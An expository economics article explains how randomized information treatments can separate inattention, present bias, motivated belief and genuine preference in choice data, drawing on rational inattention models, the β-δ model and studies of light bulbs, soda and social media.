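# Using randomized information treatments to distinguish inattention from motivational bias in choice data

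## Why the same choices can have several explanations

An information treatment is a fact or explanation that researchers show to a randomly selected group of people. The researchers then compare this group's beliefs and choices with those of a group that did not see it. Economists run such experiments when they suspect that people's choices poorly reflect what they want, and would like to know why.

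The suspicion matters because economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. They start with choice data, which record what people chose and from which options, but give no direct evidence of why. Examples are a shop's till receipts or an employer's list of who joined the pension plan. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, a choice that is easy to interpret without an experiment. Its other example is harder to interpret. Some workers put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares, and in surveys workers on average rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Their choice probably reveals confusion about risk as well as any taste for it.

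In standard theory, a choice depends jointly on preferences, constraints and beliefs (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021, *Designing Information Provision Experiments*), but choice data record only the choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect.

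### The rival explanations

People who regularly pass up something that would save them money may not have noticed the saving. Inattention means giving too little weight to a relevant fact because one has not noticed, learned or processed it, as when a car buyer compares sticker prices and forgets about fuel. *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) cites a survey in which 40 percent of Americans said they had not thought about fuel costs at all when buying their latest vehicle. Some inattention is deliberate. In the theory of rational inattention, people choose how much to learn by weighing the value of information against the time and effort of attending to it. For example, a shopper may leave an energy label unread because the likely saving is too small to justify the time.

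People may also make the same choice because they noticed the relevant information but cared too little about the future. Present bias is extra weight on whatever happens now, which economists model by multiplying everything later by a factor β below 1. Beshears and colleagues work through a case with β = 1/2, in which an investment takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β halves both and the investment looks worthwhile (−2 + 3 = 1). On the day itself, the effort counts in full but the benefit still counts for half, so the same person declines (−4 + 3 = −1).

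A third possibility is that they preferred not to believe in the saving. A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant, flattering or convenient. A homeowner who does not want to pay for insulation, and who decides that insulation firms exaggerate, may have a motivated belief. He may also just be wrong; his belief is motivated only if his wishes influenced it. An experimenter can isolate that influence by changing what people want to be true while holding the evidence fixed. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), participants complete 27 scenarios in each of two blocks; in one block they are indifferent between two urns, and in the other they prefer one. Motivational bias is a convenient term for both present bias and motivated belief, as opposed to inattention.

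Some people know exactly how much an efficient bulb would save them and still reject it because they dislike its light or the mercury in it. Economists regard this as a preference, not a mistake.

### One purchase rate, four readings

A small invented example shows how badly choice data can fail to separate these explanations. An efficient appliance costs $20 more than the standard model today and saves its owner $40 later. Leave ordinary discounting aside, so that an informed, unbiased buyer with no feelings about the appliance values it at $20 net. Buyers' tastes vary for reasons that nobody records, so let the chance of buying be

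1 / (1 + exp(−v/10)),

where v is the perceived net value in dollars. At v = 0 half of buyers take the appliance, and at v = 20 about 88 percent do.

Now suppose that 30 percent buy. Then v = 10 × ln(0.3/0.7), or about −8.5. The $20 is on the price tag and nobody misses it, so if the price counts in full, buyers are treating the $40 saving as if it were worth only about $11.50. This implies a weight of about 0.288 on the saving.

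Buyers act as if they count only 29 percent of the saving, but four different explanations fit the 30 percent purchase rate equally well. Buyers may notice only 29 percent of the saving. They may see all of it and have a β of 0.29, which is a severe bias (Beshears and colleagues used 0.5 in their illustration). They may have come to believe that the appliance saves $11.50 because this spares them the thought that they are wasting money. Or they may count the full $40, with no bias at all, and dislike the appliance by $28.50, since 40 − 20 − 28.5 is also −8.5. Economists call models observationally equivalent when they fit the same choice data equally well.

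More data of the same kind would not help much to tell the four readings apart. If the shop cuts the extra cost from $20 to $10, v rises to about 1.5 and the share of customers who buy rises to 54 percent under all four, because in each of them v is $11.50 minus the extra cost. Sales of models with larger savings would separate a fixed dislike from a proportional weight, but a noticed fraction of 0.29 and a β of 0.29 would still predict exactly the same sales. A mix of customers could also produce the 30 percent share seen at $20, if 24 percent of them took the whole saving into account and the other 76 percent ignored it.

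The 0.29 itself depends on the assumed 10 in the formula, which sets how sharply purchases respond to value. With a 5 instead, the same 30 percent would imply a weight of 0.39. Researchers can use price variation to estimate this sensitivity, but not to determine what the weight consists of.

### The same trouble in real data

Studies of car buyers provide a real counterpart to the invented weight. *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases* (Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem, 2021) studied a restatement of fuel-economy ratings that affected 1.6 million vehicles, and used the change in what buyers would pay to infer how they value fuel. Buyers treated $1 of discounted fuel costs as equivalent to between 15 and 38 cents on the purchase price. An earlier paper, *Are Consumers Myopic?* (Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer), examined how much gasoline prices shift the prices of cars with different fuel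 economy. It found implicit discount rates similar to the interest rates that car buyers pay on loans, and little evidence of myopia. Economists therefore disagree about the size of the weight for cars, and even if they agreed, its cause would remain uncertain. A buyer who weights fuel at 29 cents on the dollar may be forgetful, impatient, in denial, or simply fond of large engines.

Saving for old age poses the same problem over a longer horizon. Beshears and colleagues note that a low savings rate fits a person who foresees her future health costs but discounts the future heavily just as well as it fits a patient person who underestimates those costs.

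People who put off their tax returns until the last night may be present-biased, but someone without present bias may also wait, because the cost of doing a return varies from day to day and tomorrow may be easier. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) consider an analyst who knows the exact probability that a person finishes on each day. The analyst also knows that each day's net benefit comes from one unchanging distribution, but not what that distribution is. They prove that for any present-bias parameter β, any ordinary discount factor and any chance of finishing that never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution reproduces the behaviour, provided that the person foresees her own present bias either perfectly or not at all. Completion dates alone therefore cannot rule out β = 1, which means no present bias.

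Applied researchers usually get around this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution, but their estimates then depend heavily on that shape. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias. An analyst who assumes the wrong family of distributions estimates a β between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the family and on how much self-knowledge she assumes the person has. Some of these wrong models fit so closely that the error would be hard to detect in noisy real data.

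Other models assume no present bias. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, describe borrowers whose patience varies at random and who may overestimate how patient they will be, but whose preferences stay consistent over time. A limiting case of their model corresponds to a present-biased borrower who is completely unaware of the bias. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, go further and assume that agents are perfectly patient but have poor foresight. They give the example of a driver who hits a pothole after mistaking it for a small one from a distance. The driver misjudged the pothole's size, which doesn't imply caring less about a jolt because it is in the future. Similarly, an agent who perceives a distant reward imprecisely will sensibly adjust her estimate towards what such rewards are usually worth. If her perception is less precise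 for more distant rewards, those rewards will affect her choices less. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting and argue that an observer will find it hard to distinguish from a real time preference.

Allowing for inattention also makes preferences harder to infer, because an option that a person never considered reveals nothing about her tastes. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) measured this loss on experimental data in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*. Under the standard model of limited attention, they could recover no preferences for 63 percent of subjects. When they assumed that everybody makes at least one comparison before deciding, they could recover some preferences for every subject, but in total only a third of what they would have recovered under full attention.

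### Telling everyone the true saving

Unlike impatient agents, Gabaix and Laibson's agents would stop discounting if they were fully informed about the future, and an experimenter can use this difference. The appliance example works the same way. The experimenter could tell every buyer, clearly and credibly, that the appliance saves $40. We assume that this message is what Allcott and Taubinsky call a pure nudge, an information treatment that fully informs people, draws their full attention to the saving and has no other effect.

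| Explanation | Net value before the message | Net value after it | Share buying, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention: notices 29% of the saving | −$8.50 | $20 | 30%, then 88% |
| Present bias: β = 0.29 | −$8.50 | −$8.50 | 30%, then 30% |
| Motivated belief: "it saves $11.50" | −$8.50 | between −$8.50 and $20 | 30%, then 30% to 88% |
| Real dislike worth $28.50 | −$8.50 | −$8.50 | 30%, then 30% |

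Once the inattentive group learns the fact it was missing, it behaves like the informed, unbiased buyer. The present-biased group already knew about the $40, and hearing about it again doesn't make the money arrive sooner. People who dislike the appliance also already knew. Motivated believers are harder to place because they have a reason to hold their belief, so they may accept the correction, dismiss it or move partway toward it. The updating coefficient measures the share of the gap between a person's earlier belief and the information shown that the person closes, from 0 to 1. At 0 they stay at 30 percent, at 0.5 they move to 59 percent, and at 1 they reach 88 percent.

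Researchers inform a random half of buyers and use the rest as a comparison group. They randomize because people who seek out a fact differ from people who do not. A shopper who looks up running costs probably cares about them already, so her purchase shows little about how others would react to the information. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) describes an experiment designed to address this problem. Subjects first said which vaccine information they would like to see, and the researchers then randomly assigned them either what they had picked or something else. This let the researchers observe how people respond to facts they would not have chosen to learn.

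It also helps to ask people what they believe beforehand. Learning that the appliance saves $40 will discourage any buyers who thought it saved $70 and encourage those who thought it saved $11.50, so average demand can stay the same even though everyone has learned something. Haaland and colleagues recommend recording prior beliefs partly for this reason. Manski argued more broadly for measuring expectations instead of assuming them, which would help somewhat here. A buyer who says "$40" and still declines knows the saving, though she may not have thought of it in the shop. If she says "$11.50", she is wrong about the saving, but her answer doesn't show whether she believes that figure because it is comfortable.

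Information alone does not separate present bias from preference, because 30 percent of each group takes the appliance both before and after the message. Better wording or a larger sample would not distinguish them, so the experimenter has to change something else, such as when people pay. Partial responses are also ambiguous. If 59 percent of informed buyers take the appliance, the population may be half inattentive and half present-biased, or it may consist entirely of motivated believers who closed about 43 percent of the gap.

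Allcott and Taubinsky's lightbulb experiment produced a partial response of this kind. A compact fluorescent bulb saved about $40 over its life compared with incandescents and came in packages that cost about $4, but in 2010 only 28 percent of the American household sockets that could hold such a bulb had one. In a nationally representative online sample, information about energy costs and bulb lifetimes raised the efficient bulb's market share by about 12 percentage points and average willingness to pay for it by $2.30. In a second experiment, in real shops, information had no statistically significant effect on market share. Ignorance and inattention evidently explain some of the neglected saving. But many people still chose incandescents after receiving the information, and the experiment does not establish whether they disliked the new bulbs or had a bias that information does not correct.

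### What turns on the explanation

A government that wants households to buy more efficient appliances could print the saving on a label or offer a rebate. In the example, a $10 rebate raises purchases from 30 to 54 percent under every explanation, so an official who only has to forecast the rebate's effect does not need to know which explanation is true. The label nearly triples purchases if buyers are inattentive, but has no effect if they are present-biased or dislike the appliance. The official could not predict the label's effect from sales records at varying prices, even if they covered a century.

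The explanations also differ in whether there is a mistake to correct. The inattentive buyer who declines is typically giving up $20 of value by her own standards. Her informed choice, meaning what she chooses after receiving, understanding and attending to the relevant facts, would be to buy. The buyer with the real dislike has already made her informed choice, and a rule forcing the appliance on her would leave her $8.50 worse off. The present-biased buyer is informed too and still declines, but a month ahead she would favour the purchase, because β then shrinks the cost and the saving alike, and the $40 saving exceeds the $20 cost. Beshears and colleagues hold that revealed preferences cannot reliably show which of her two choices should count, and that economists need a further ethical assumption to decide. For the motivated believer, one might also ask how much she valued the comfortable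 belief.

Allcott and Taubinsky show that a policymaker choosing a subsidy needs to know the average size of people's mistakes, among those whose choices the subsidy would change, but doesn't need to know the psychology behind the mistakes once that average is known. The average is hard to measure because an information treatment captures only the mistakes that information removes. About 38 percent of their informed participants valued the two kinds of bulb almost equally, which was unexpected for people taking a large saving fully into account. These participants may have expected to break or discard the bulbs early, in which case they were making no mistake, or some bias may have survived the information. In the main calculation, which counts only the mistakes that information removed, a ban on incandescent bulbs leaves consumers worse off on balance, but in a rough alternative that treats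 this group as biased, the ban leaves them better off.

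## How an inattentive person responds to information

The simplest model of inattention gives a neglected cost or benefit a fixed weight below 1, like the weight of 0.29 on the appliance's saving. This weight is the same whether $40 or $4,000 is at stake, and it doesn't explain why a person notices some facts and misses others. The theory of rational inattention replaces the fixed weight with the person's decision about how much to learn, so it predicts how attention will change when the stakes change or when a researcher makes a fact easier to take in.

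The theory began with Sims (2003). *Implications of rational inattention* borrowed from engineering the idea of a communication channel with limited capacity. A telegraph wire can carry only so much information per second, and Sims supposed that there is a similar limit on the flow of information from what a person observes to how she acts. In a later chapter, *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, he proposed that this one limit might explain several of the frictions and delays that economists find in macroeconomics and finance.

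### Choosing how much to learn

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the theory to a choice between separate options. The decision maker starts with beliefs about what each option may be worth. She can investigate in any way she likes, and then she picks the option that looks best. She maximizes

expected payoff − κ × (uncertainty before learning − expected uncertainty after learning).

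Here κ is the utility a person gives up for each unit of information. Entropy measures her uncertainty. It is the sum, over all possibilities, of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin has an entropy of log 2. Matějka and McKay justify this measure by imagining a person asking yes-or-no questions and giving up the same utility for each one. The expected number of questions she needs is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

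They show that her best strategy leaves her choices partly random. The probability that she chooses option i is

P(i | v) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(vⱼ/κ),

where v is the list of true payoffs, vᵢ is the true payoff of option i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options j. The term pᵢ is the probability that she chooses option i averaged over all the payoffs she thought possible, so it reflects her first impressions. If information is very expensive, the true payoffs hardly matter and she goes by first impressions. As κ approaches zero, she almost always picks the best option.

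In a simplified version of an example from Matějka and McKay, a commuter chooses between a train worth 0.75 to her and a bus worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, which are equally likely. When κ is 0.5, finding out about the bus is not worth the effort, so she takes the train every day, even when the bus is fast. If all the payoffs double, she starts to check, and takes the bus on about 46 percent of fast days and fewer than 2 percent of slow ones. A person with a fixed attention weight would not change her behaviour, and neither would a person with Sims's fixed capacity, who has the same amount of attention available whatever the stakes. Matějka and McKay note that fixed capacity and a constant κ lead to the same formula within any one problem, and make different predictions only when the problem changes.

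When all the options look alike beforehand, the pᵢ are equal and cancel out, leaving the logit formula that also described purchases of the appliance. Those purchases looked random because of unrecorded differences in taste, whereas here people with identical tastes produce the same curve because they learn imperfectly. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the overlap extends beyond the logit. For given initial beliefs and a suitable cost of information, rationally inattentive people can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds a random taste to each option's known value.

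### Testing for chosen attention

A test is possible with richer data, where the analyst knows the true state of the world each time a person chooses and can see how often the person makes each choice in each state. Caplin and Dean (2015) worked out when such data fit some cost of information, whatever that cost may be. Their test, which Denti and Ravid (2023) compare with their own in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, has two parts.

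One condition is that people make the best use of what they have learned. A person violates it if she could do better by always replacing one action with another. For example, suppose a forecaster loses equally from either kind of error, and it stays dry on 60 percent of the days for which she announces rain. She would have done better to announce dry weather on all of those days. The cost of information cannot explain her mistake, because she could make the switch without learning anything more.

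The other part compares several decision problems to check whether the person could raise her total payoff by moving the information she gathered in one problem to another. For example, suppose a person takes two quizzes that differ only in the prize for a correct answer. She answers correctly 90 percent of the time for $1 and 70 percent of the time for $10, so she expects $0.90 + $7.00 = $7.90 in total. If she had swapped her effort between the quizzes, she would have expected $0.70 + $9.00 = $9.70 for the same total effort. Her choices therefore rule out optimal attention under every cost of information. They would have passed if she had been more accurate on the $10 quiz than on the $1 quiz.

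Denti and Ravid show how much of this depends on comparing several problems. They study one game at a time, in which several players learn and then act, and ask which patterns of behaviour could come from players who choose their information at a cost and which from players who are given it. The only extra restriction on players who choose their information is that they never learn a distinction that makes no difference to what they should do. In most games this restriction rules out almost nothing, because every pattern that free information could produce has patterns arbitrarily close to it that satisfy the restriction. Without further assumptions about the cost of information, or an unusually structured setting, an observer cannot tell from behaviour in a single game whether people chose their information or were given it.

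The players' welfare can still depend heavily on whether their information was free. In one of Denti and Ravid's examples, two investors each earn 2 if both fund the better of two projects, 1 if both fund the worse one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose their information leads them both to always fund the worse project, so each earns 1. Each keeps the full amount if the information was free, but may be left with anything between 0.5 and 1 if they had to acquire it. The lower figure is what an investor could earn without learning anything, by always funding the same project and matching the other investor half the time. Observers who wrongly assume that information was free will overstate how well off people are. They may also undervalue an information treatment that changes no choices, since it can still spare people the work of acquiring the information themselves.

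### Attention before, during and after a survey

Participants in an information experiment have usually had years to learn the fact it gives them. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, in *Rational inattention during an RCT*, model learning both before and during the experiment. In their model, people follow a changing quantity, such as inflation. Each period it keeps a fraction ρ of its previous value and receives a random shock with variance σ². People never know the quantity exactly, and the variance of their belief measures their uncertainty.

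Uncertainty reduces a person's utility by γ times this variance in every period. The number γ, the importance of being informed, combines how much a wrong decision harms her with how strongly the right decision depends on the quantity. Attention also reduces her utility, by µ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of her variance beforehand to her variance afterward.

Researchers then call some people into a survey without warning and show them the current value. Taking it in still requires effort, but the price of attention drops from µ to a lower λ, because someone who is already answering questions about inflation gives up less by thinking about it. Respondents read with as much care as they find worthwhile, so each absorbs the true value plus some noise. Her belief changes according to

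new belief = old belief + G × (value absorbed − old belief).

G is the updating coefficient, and the rules of probability tie it to the two variances:

G = 1 − (variance after treatment / variance before treatment).

If reading the information halves the variance of a person's belief, G is 0.5. Researchers can estimate G from how closely people's final beliefs follow their earlier ones. A difference of 1 in earlier beliefs predicts a difference of 1 in final beliefs in the comparison group, but only 1 − G in the treated group.

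Write x for the variance before the treatment and y for the variance after it. A person who pays attention at every stage chooses them so that

γ − µ/x + δµ/(x + σ²/ρ²) = 0 before the survey, and

γ − λ/y + δµ/(y + σ²/ρ²) = 0 during it,

where δ is the ordinary discount factor. The three terms describe what happens if she lets her belief become slightly vaguer. She loses γ today, saves some attention today, and has to spend more attention next period because part of the vagueness carries over. The two conditions differ only in today's price of attention.

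### Why people who care more respond less

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt illustrate the model with ρ = 0.9, σ² = 1, δ = 0.99, µ = 2/ln 2 and λ = 0.75µ. The penalty for each halving of the variance is then 2 in daily life and 1.5 in the survey. For a person with γ = 1, the first condition gives x = 1.378 and the second gives y = 0.934, so G = 1 − 0.934/1.378 ≈ 0.32. A person who cares three times as much starts the survey with a variance of 0.638 and finishes with 0.462, so her G is about 0.28.

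More generally, Proposition 1 states that G falls as γ rises, provided that the quantity persists over time and that people pay attention before the survey, during it and in the period after it. The person with γ = 3 reads more carefully than the person with γ = 1, so the noise in what she absorbs has a lower variance, about 1.7 against 2.9. This raises G, but she also knew more to begin with, which lowers it by more.

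The last term of each condition explains this result. If people cared only about today, that term would vanish and the solutions would be x = µ/γ and y = λ/γ. Tripling γ would then cut both variances to a third, and G would be 1 − λ/µ = 0.25 for everyone. In the full model, G is higher because respondents learn extra during the survey, when attention takes less effort than usual, and so need less attention next period. For a person with a high γ, this future saving is small relative to the benefit of being right today, so her G is closer to 0.25.

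Proposition 3 shows that, under the same conditions, G falls when the shocks become larger, because people follow a volatile quantity more closely in daily life. G rises when attention takes more effort both in daily life and in the survey, with the ratio λ/µ unchanged. The prediction about shocks helps distinguish this model from one in which respondents cannot choose how carefully they read. Starting from γ = 1, raising σ² from 1 to 4 lowers G from 0.32 to 0.27. If the noise in the survey instead stayed fixed at its original variance of 2.9, the same change would raise G to 0.41.

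This assumes that people could have looked the fact up earlier. If they could not, everyone arrives with the same variance, σ²/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.26, however much they care. Caring then affects only reading, so people who care more now respond more. The table compares the two situations, assuming in the second that people also have no chance to learn the fact after the survey.

| Fact shown in the survey | Importance γ | Variance before | Variance after | G |
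|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | 1 | 1.378 | 0.934 | 0.32 |
| Already public | 3 | 0.638 | 0.462 | 0.28 |
| Unavailable elsewhere | 1 | 5.263 | 0.429 | 0.92 |
| Unavailable elsewhere | 3 | 5.263 | 0.143 | 0.97 |

Some people care too little about a public fact to follow it, and Proposition 2 deals with them. People who ignore the fact both in daily life and in the survey have a G of zero, which a small rise in γ doesn't change. Those who ignore it in daily life but read about it in the survey have a G that rises with γ. A third group follows the fact in daily life but learns so much from the survey that they can stop following it for a while. Their G may rise or fall as γ rises.

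With the parameters above, G is zero until γ reaches about 0.08, rises to a peak of about 0.37 near γ = 0.54, and then falls. Two different people can therefore have the same coefficient G. A person with γ = 0.12 has a G of about 0.28, and so does a person with γ = 3, who cares 25 times as much. Before the survey, the variance of the first person's belief is almost 5, while the second's is 0.64. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that researchers tell such people apart by asking whether they usually follow the subject and whether they plan to follow it soon, and by measuring their attention during the survey.

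### What a weak or strong response shows

A person who responds weakly to information may still be inattentive. Among people who already follow a public fact, a person with γ = 3 updates less than a person with γ = 1, but she is still imperfectly informed, and her remaining uncertainty causes her a larger loss per period (3 × 0.638 = 1.91, against 1.38). Reading the information reduces her loss in the survey period by about 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the person with γ = 1. An official who used updating coefficients to decide whom to inform would therefore give priority to the person with γ = 1, who benefits less.

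A strong response does not show that a person was making a costly mistake. She may have neglected the fact because it made little difference to her. In the model nobody makes a mistake, since everyone correctly weighs the benefit of attention against its cost, but real people may do worse. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, studied demand for aids to attention such as reminders and planning prompts. In all their experiments, demand rose with the reward for being attentive, but by less than it would if people correctly perceived their own attention costs. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error. Some neglect may therefore be a mistake, but researchers need evidence of this kind to show it, because a large G is consistent with both mistaken and optimal neglect.

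Responses in the survey are also a poor guide to attention in daily life. When the quantity changes unexpectedly in daily life, a person with γ = 3 picks up about 58 percent of the change in the same period and a person with γ = 1 picks up 35 percent, but in the survey the person with γ = 1 responds more. Maćkowiak (2025) explains in *Rational inattention and information provision experiments* why this contrast matters to central banks. An announcement of a new interest rate adds to what people can know, so the model predicts that it will have most effect on those who care. A striking media campaign that repeats public facts resembles a survey treatment and may have less effect on them. A routine press conference repeats public facts without making them easier to absorb, and people who respond strongly in surveys may barely notice it.

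Some published findings fit these predictions. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt cite inflation surveys by Cavallo and colleagues and by Weber and colleagues, in which people respond less to information when inflation is high. In their interpretation, high inflation makes being informed more important, or comes with larger shocks, and both lower G. This is plausible, but the surveys do not measure γ directly. Weber and colleagues also explain their results with a different model, in which people can learn the official inflation rate exactly at a fixed cost.

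Experiments on education show why researchers need to know whether a fact was already available. Dizon-Ross gave parents information about their children's school results that they could already have obtained. Jensen told students about the returns to schooling in a place where, he emphasizes, nobody could have looked them up. If the model is right, a strong response in the first experiment may mean that errors matter little to the parents, or that their attention is scarce in daily life. A strong response in the second may mean that the answer matters a great deal to the students.

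After an information treatment, a rationally inattentive person can pay less attention for a while because she already knows more than usual. One period after treatment in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's simulation, a person whose attention never adjusts is about 70 percent further from the comparison group than one who cuts back. An effect that fades quickly may therefore mean that people cut back their own learning, not necessarily that they forgot the information or stopped believing it.

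People who know that information is coming may also change how much research they do beforehand. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, found that the effect depends on how undecided they are. Their subjects guessed whether a jar was mostly red or mostly blue, and could pay to see balls drawn from it. A subject who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no more free draws to come, would need to buy at least three more balls before they could change her guess, so she usually does best to buy none. A subject who has seen two red balls and expects two more free draws is equally confident in red, but a single purchased ball could change her guess if both free draws are blue. As the theory predicts, subjects who leaned towards one colour bought more information when they expected free draws later, and subjects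 who were evenly split bought less. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt avoid this complication by assuming that the survey comes as a surprise, which may not be true for participants in repeated experiments.

Information experiments also tend to change beliefs more than actions, and rational inattention offers one explanation. The people who update their beliefs most may be those whose best action hardly depends on the information, so they have little reason to change what they do. The same gap could appear if people accept the information and see that they ought to act on it, but put off doing so.

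## How a present-biased person responds to information

People who learn that an appliance will save them money, and who agree that they should buy it, may still leave the shop without it. Economists usually describe such behaviour with the β-δ model of present bias. David Laibson applied it to saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used it to study procrastination in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). A person judges any plan from today's standpoint as

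today's payoff + β × (δ × next period's payoff + δ² × the payoff after that + …).

The ordinary discount factor δ reduces a payoff's weight further with each period of delay, whereas β reduces the weight of every payoff after today by the same proportion. If β is 0.6 and δ is 1, a payoff loses 40 percent of its weight when it is delayed from today to tomorrow, and no more when it is delayed from tomorrow to next year.

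O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who expect to behave patiently from tomorrow onwards. Suppose a buyer with a β of 0.6 knows that the $20 appliance from the earlier example will save her $40 later, and she can buy it this week or next. Buying now is worth −20 + 0.6 × 40 = $4. Buying next week is worth 0.6 × (40 − 20) = $12, because β also discounts the cost when it is in the future, so she waits. If she is naive, she expects to buy next week, but then she faces the same comparison and waits again. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will be tempted to wait again, which gives her a reason to buy now or find a way to commit herself.

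Many people probably fall between these extremes. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment with real work tasks to jointly estimate how present-biased people are and how well they foresee their own bias.

Researchers who use information treatments often ask people what they intend to do. A naive buyer who has just learned about the $40 will sincerely say she is going to buy the appliance. Information can therefore raise stated intentions a good deal without raising purchases.

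### What information changes and what it leaves

Suppose instead that the shop offers the appliance only once, so the buyer can't postpone. She pays c today and expects a benefit b one period later, so the purchase is worth −c + βδb to her. If news raises the benefit she expects by Δ, the purchase is worth −c + βδ(b + Δ), which is βδΔ more.

Present-biased people therefore respond to facts they lacked, but less than other people would. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, a buyer who learns that the saving is $10 larger than she thought will pay $6 more for the appliance. Δ was zero for the present-biased buyers in the earlier example because they already knew about the whole $40.

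Real buyers may be both inattentive and present-biased. In the example, buyers acted as if they counted only 29 percent of the saving. They would act this way if they noticed 48 percent of it and had a β of 0.6, since 0.48 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A message that makes them notice the whole saving raises the saving they perceive from $19.20 to $40, and raises the value they place on the purchase by 0.6 × $20.80 = $12.48.

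| Buyers | Net value | Share buying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the message: notice 48% of the saving, β = 0.6 | −$8.48 | 30% |
| After the message: notice all of it, β = 0.6 | $4.00 | 60% |
| Fully informed, with no present bias | $20.00 | 88% |

Information raises purchases from 30 to about 60 percent, leaving a gap between 60 and 88 percent. Only this remaining gap, worth $16 a buyer, can be present bias acting directly on the purchase, because it would persist even if people with the same β were better informed.

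Something other than present bias could explain the gap. Buyers with no present bias who noticed 69 percent of the saving and disliked the appliance by $16 would also go from 30 to 60 percent. A researcher would again have to vary something else, such as when buyers pay, to tell the two groups apart.

The two weights multiply, so the effect of removing one bias depends on whether the other is still there. The table therefore doesn't show that inattention causes about half of the problem and present bias the other half. If present bias were removed first, the value of the purchase would rise by $7.68 to −$0.80, and the share buying would reach 48 percent. Information would then raise the value by $20.80 and the share buying by another 40 percentage points. A researcher who reports the share of a shortfall that comes from inattention needs to say which bias is assumed to be removed first.

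Present bias may cause some of the inattention. Reading a label takes effort now, and any benefit comes later. If reading costs a shopper the equivalent of $3 today and would improve her later payoff by $4 on average, she would read the label if she had no present bias. With a β of 0.6, the improvement is worth only $2.40 to her, so she doesn't. If researchers then give her the information, she responds as an ordinary inattentive shopper would, and they can't tell from her response that impatience kept her from learning it herself.

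### Why researchers measure beliefs first

The formula βδΔ has two unknowns, β and Δ, and researchers can infer only their product from purchases. A rise of $12.48 in what people will pay could equally come from buyers with a β of 0.6 who had underestimated the saving by $20.80 or from buyers with no present bias who had underestimated it by $12.48. Researchers who ask people to estimate the saving before the treatment can tell which explanation is closer to the truth. If they ask the treated group only afterwards, they learn what people believe now, and people who have just seen the right answer are poor judges of what they believed before.

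Measuring beliefs again after the treatment is also useful, because people may not fully accept what they read. Someone with no present bias who started at $19.20 and closed 60 percent of the gap would also raise her valuation by $12.48. But her final belief would be about $31.70, while the present-biased buyer's would be $40.

With both measurements, researchers can divide the change in valuation by the change in belief. This ratio estimates βδ, provided that the treatment changed only beliefs. That condition fails for people who knew about the saving but weren't thinking of it. The message may make them value the appliance more without changing their belief, in which case the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

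### Sugary drinks

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, measured lack of knowledge and lack of self-control separately for the same households, without using an information treatment. They surveyed about 18,000 American households that already recorded their grocery purchases for a market-research panel. They measured knowledge with a nutrition quiz, and self-control by asking people how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

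Households in the lowest tenth for nutrition knowledge bought more than twice as many sugary drinks as those in the highest tenth. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimated how purchases varied with both knowledge and self-control, holding constant income, education, stated tastes and other characteristics. They used these estimates to predict that the average household would consume 31 to 37 percent fewer sugary drinks if every household knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and nutritionists do and had no self-control problem.

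This approach lets researchers estimate both biases without informing anyone, and it covers habits that a single message might never change. But the researchers did not randomize knowledge or self-control. People who dislike sweet drinks may more readily say that they control how much of them they drink, and people who care about health may read more about nutrition. The controls for taste and health concern address this only to the extent that survey answers measure them accurately. An information treatment would give firmer evidence about knowledge but none about self-control.

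### Social media

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) randomized payments and time limits instead of information. The 2020 experiment covered about 2,000 American adults and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (Hamilton Project, 2026). One treatment, the bonus, paid people to cut their use for three weeks. The other, the limit, let them set caps on their future screen time.

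The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while the payments lasted. People who had received the bonus still used social media for 19 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer minutes in the next three weeks. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, because using less now makes it easier to use less later.

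The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. A person who understood her own habits would have started cutting back at once, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. This let the researchers test whether people think about habit formation, and their evidence suggests that people are inattentive to it.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, although nobody was paying these participants to use less. A person who expected to follow her own plans would have no reason to cap her future use, so the response suggests that people have self-control problems and partly foresee them. Their foresight was incomplete because they tended to use social media more than they had predicted. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all these results and attributed 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems.

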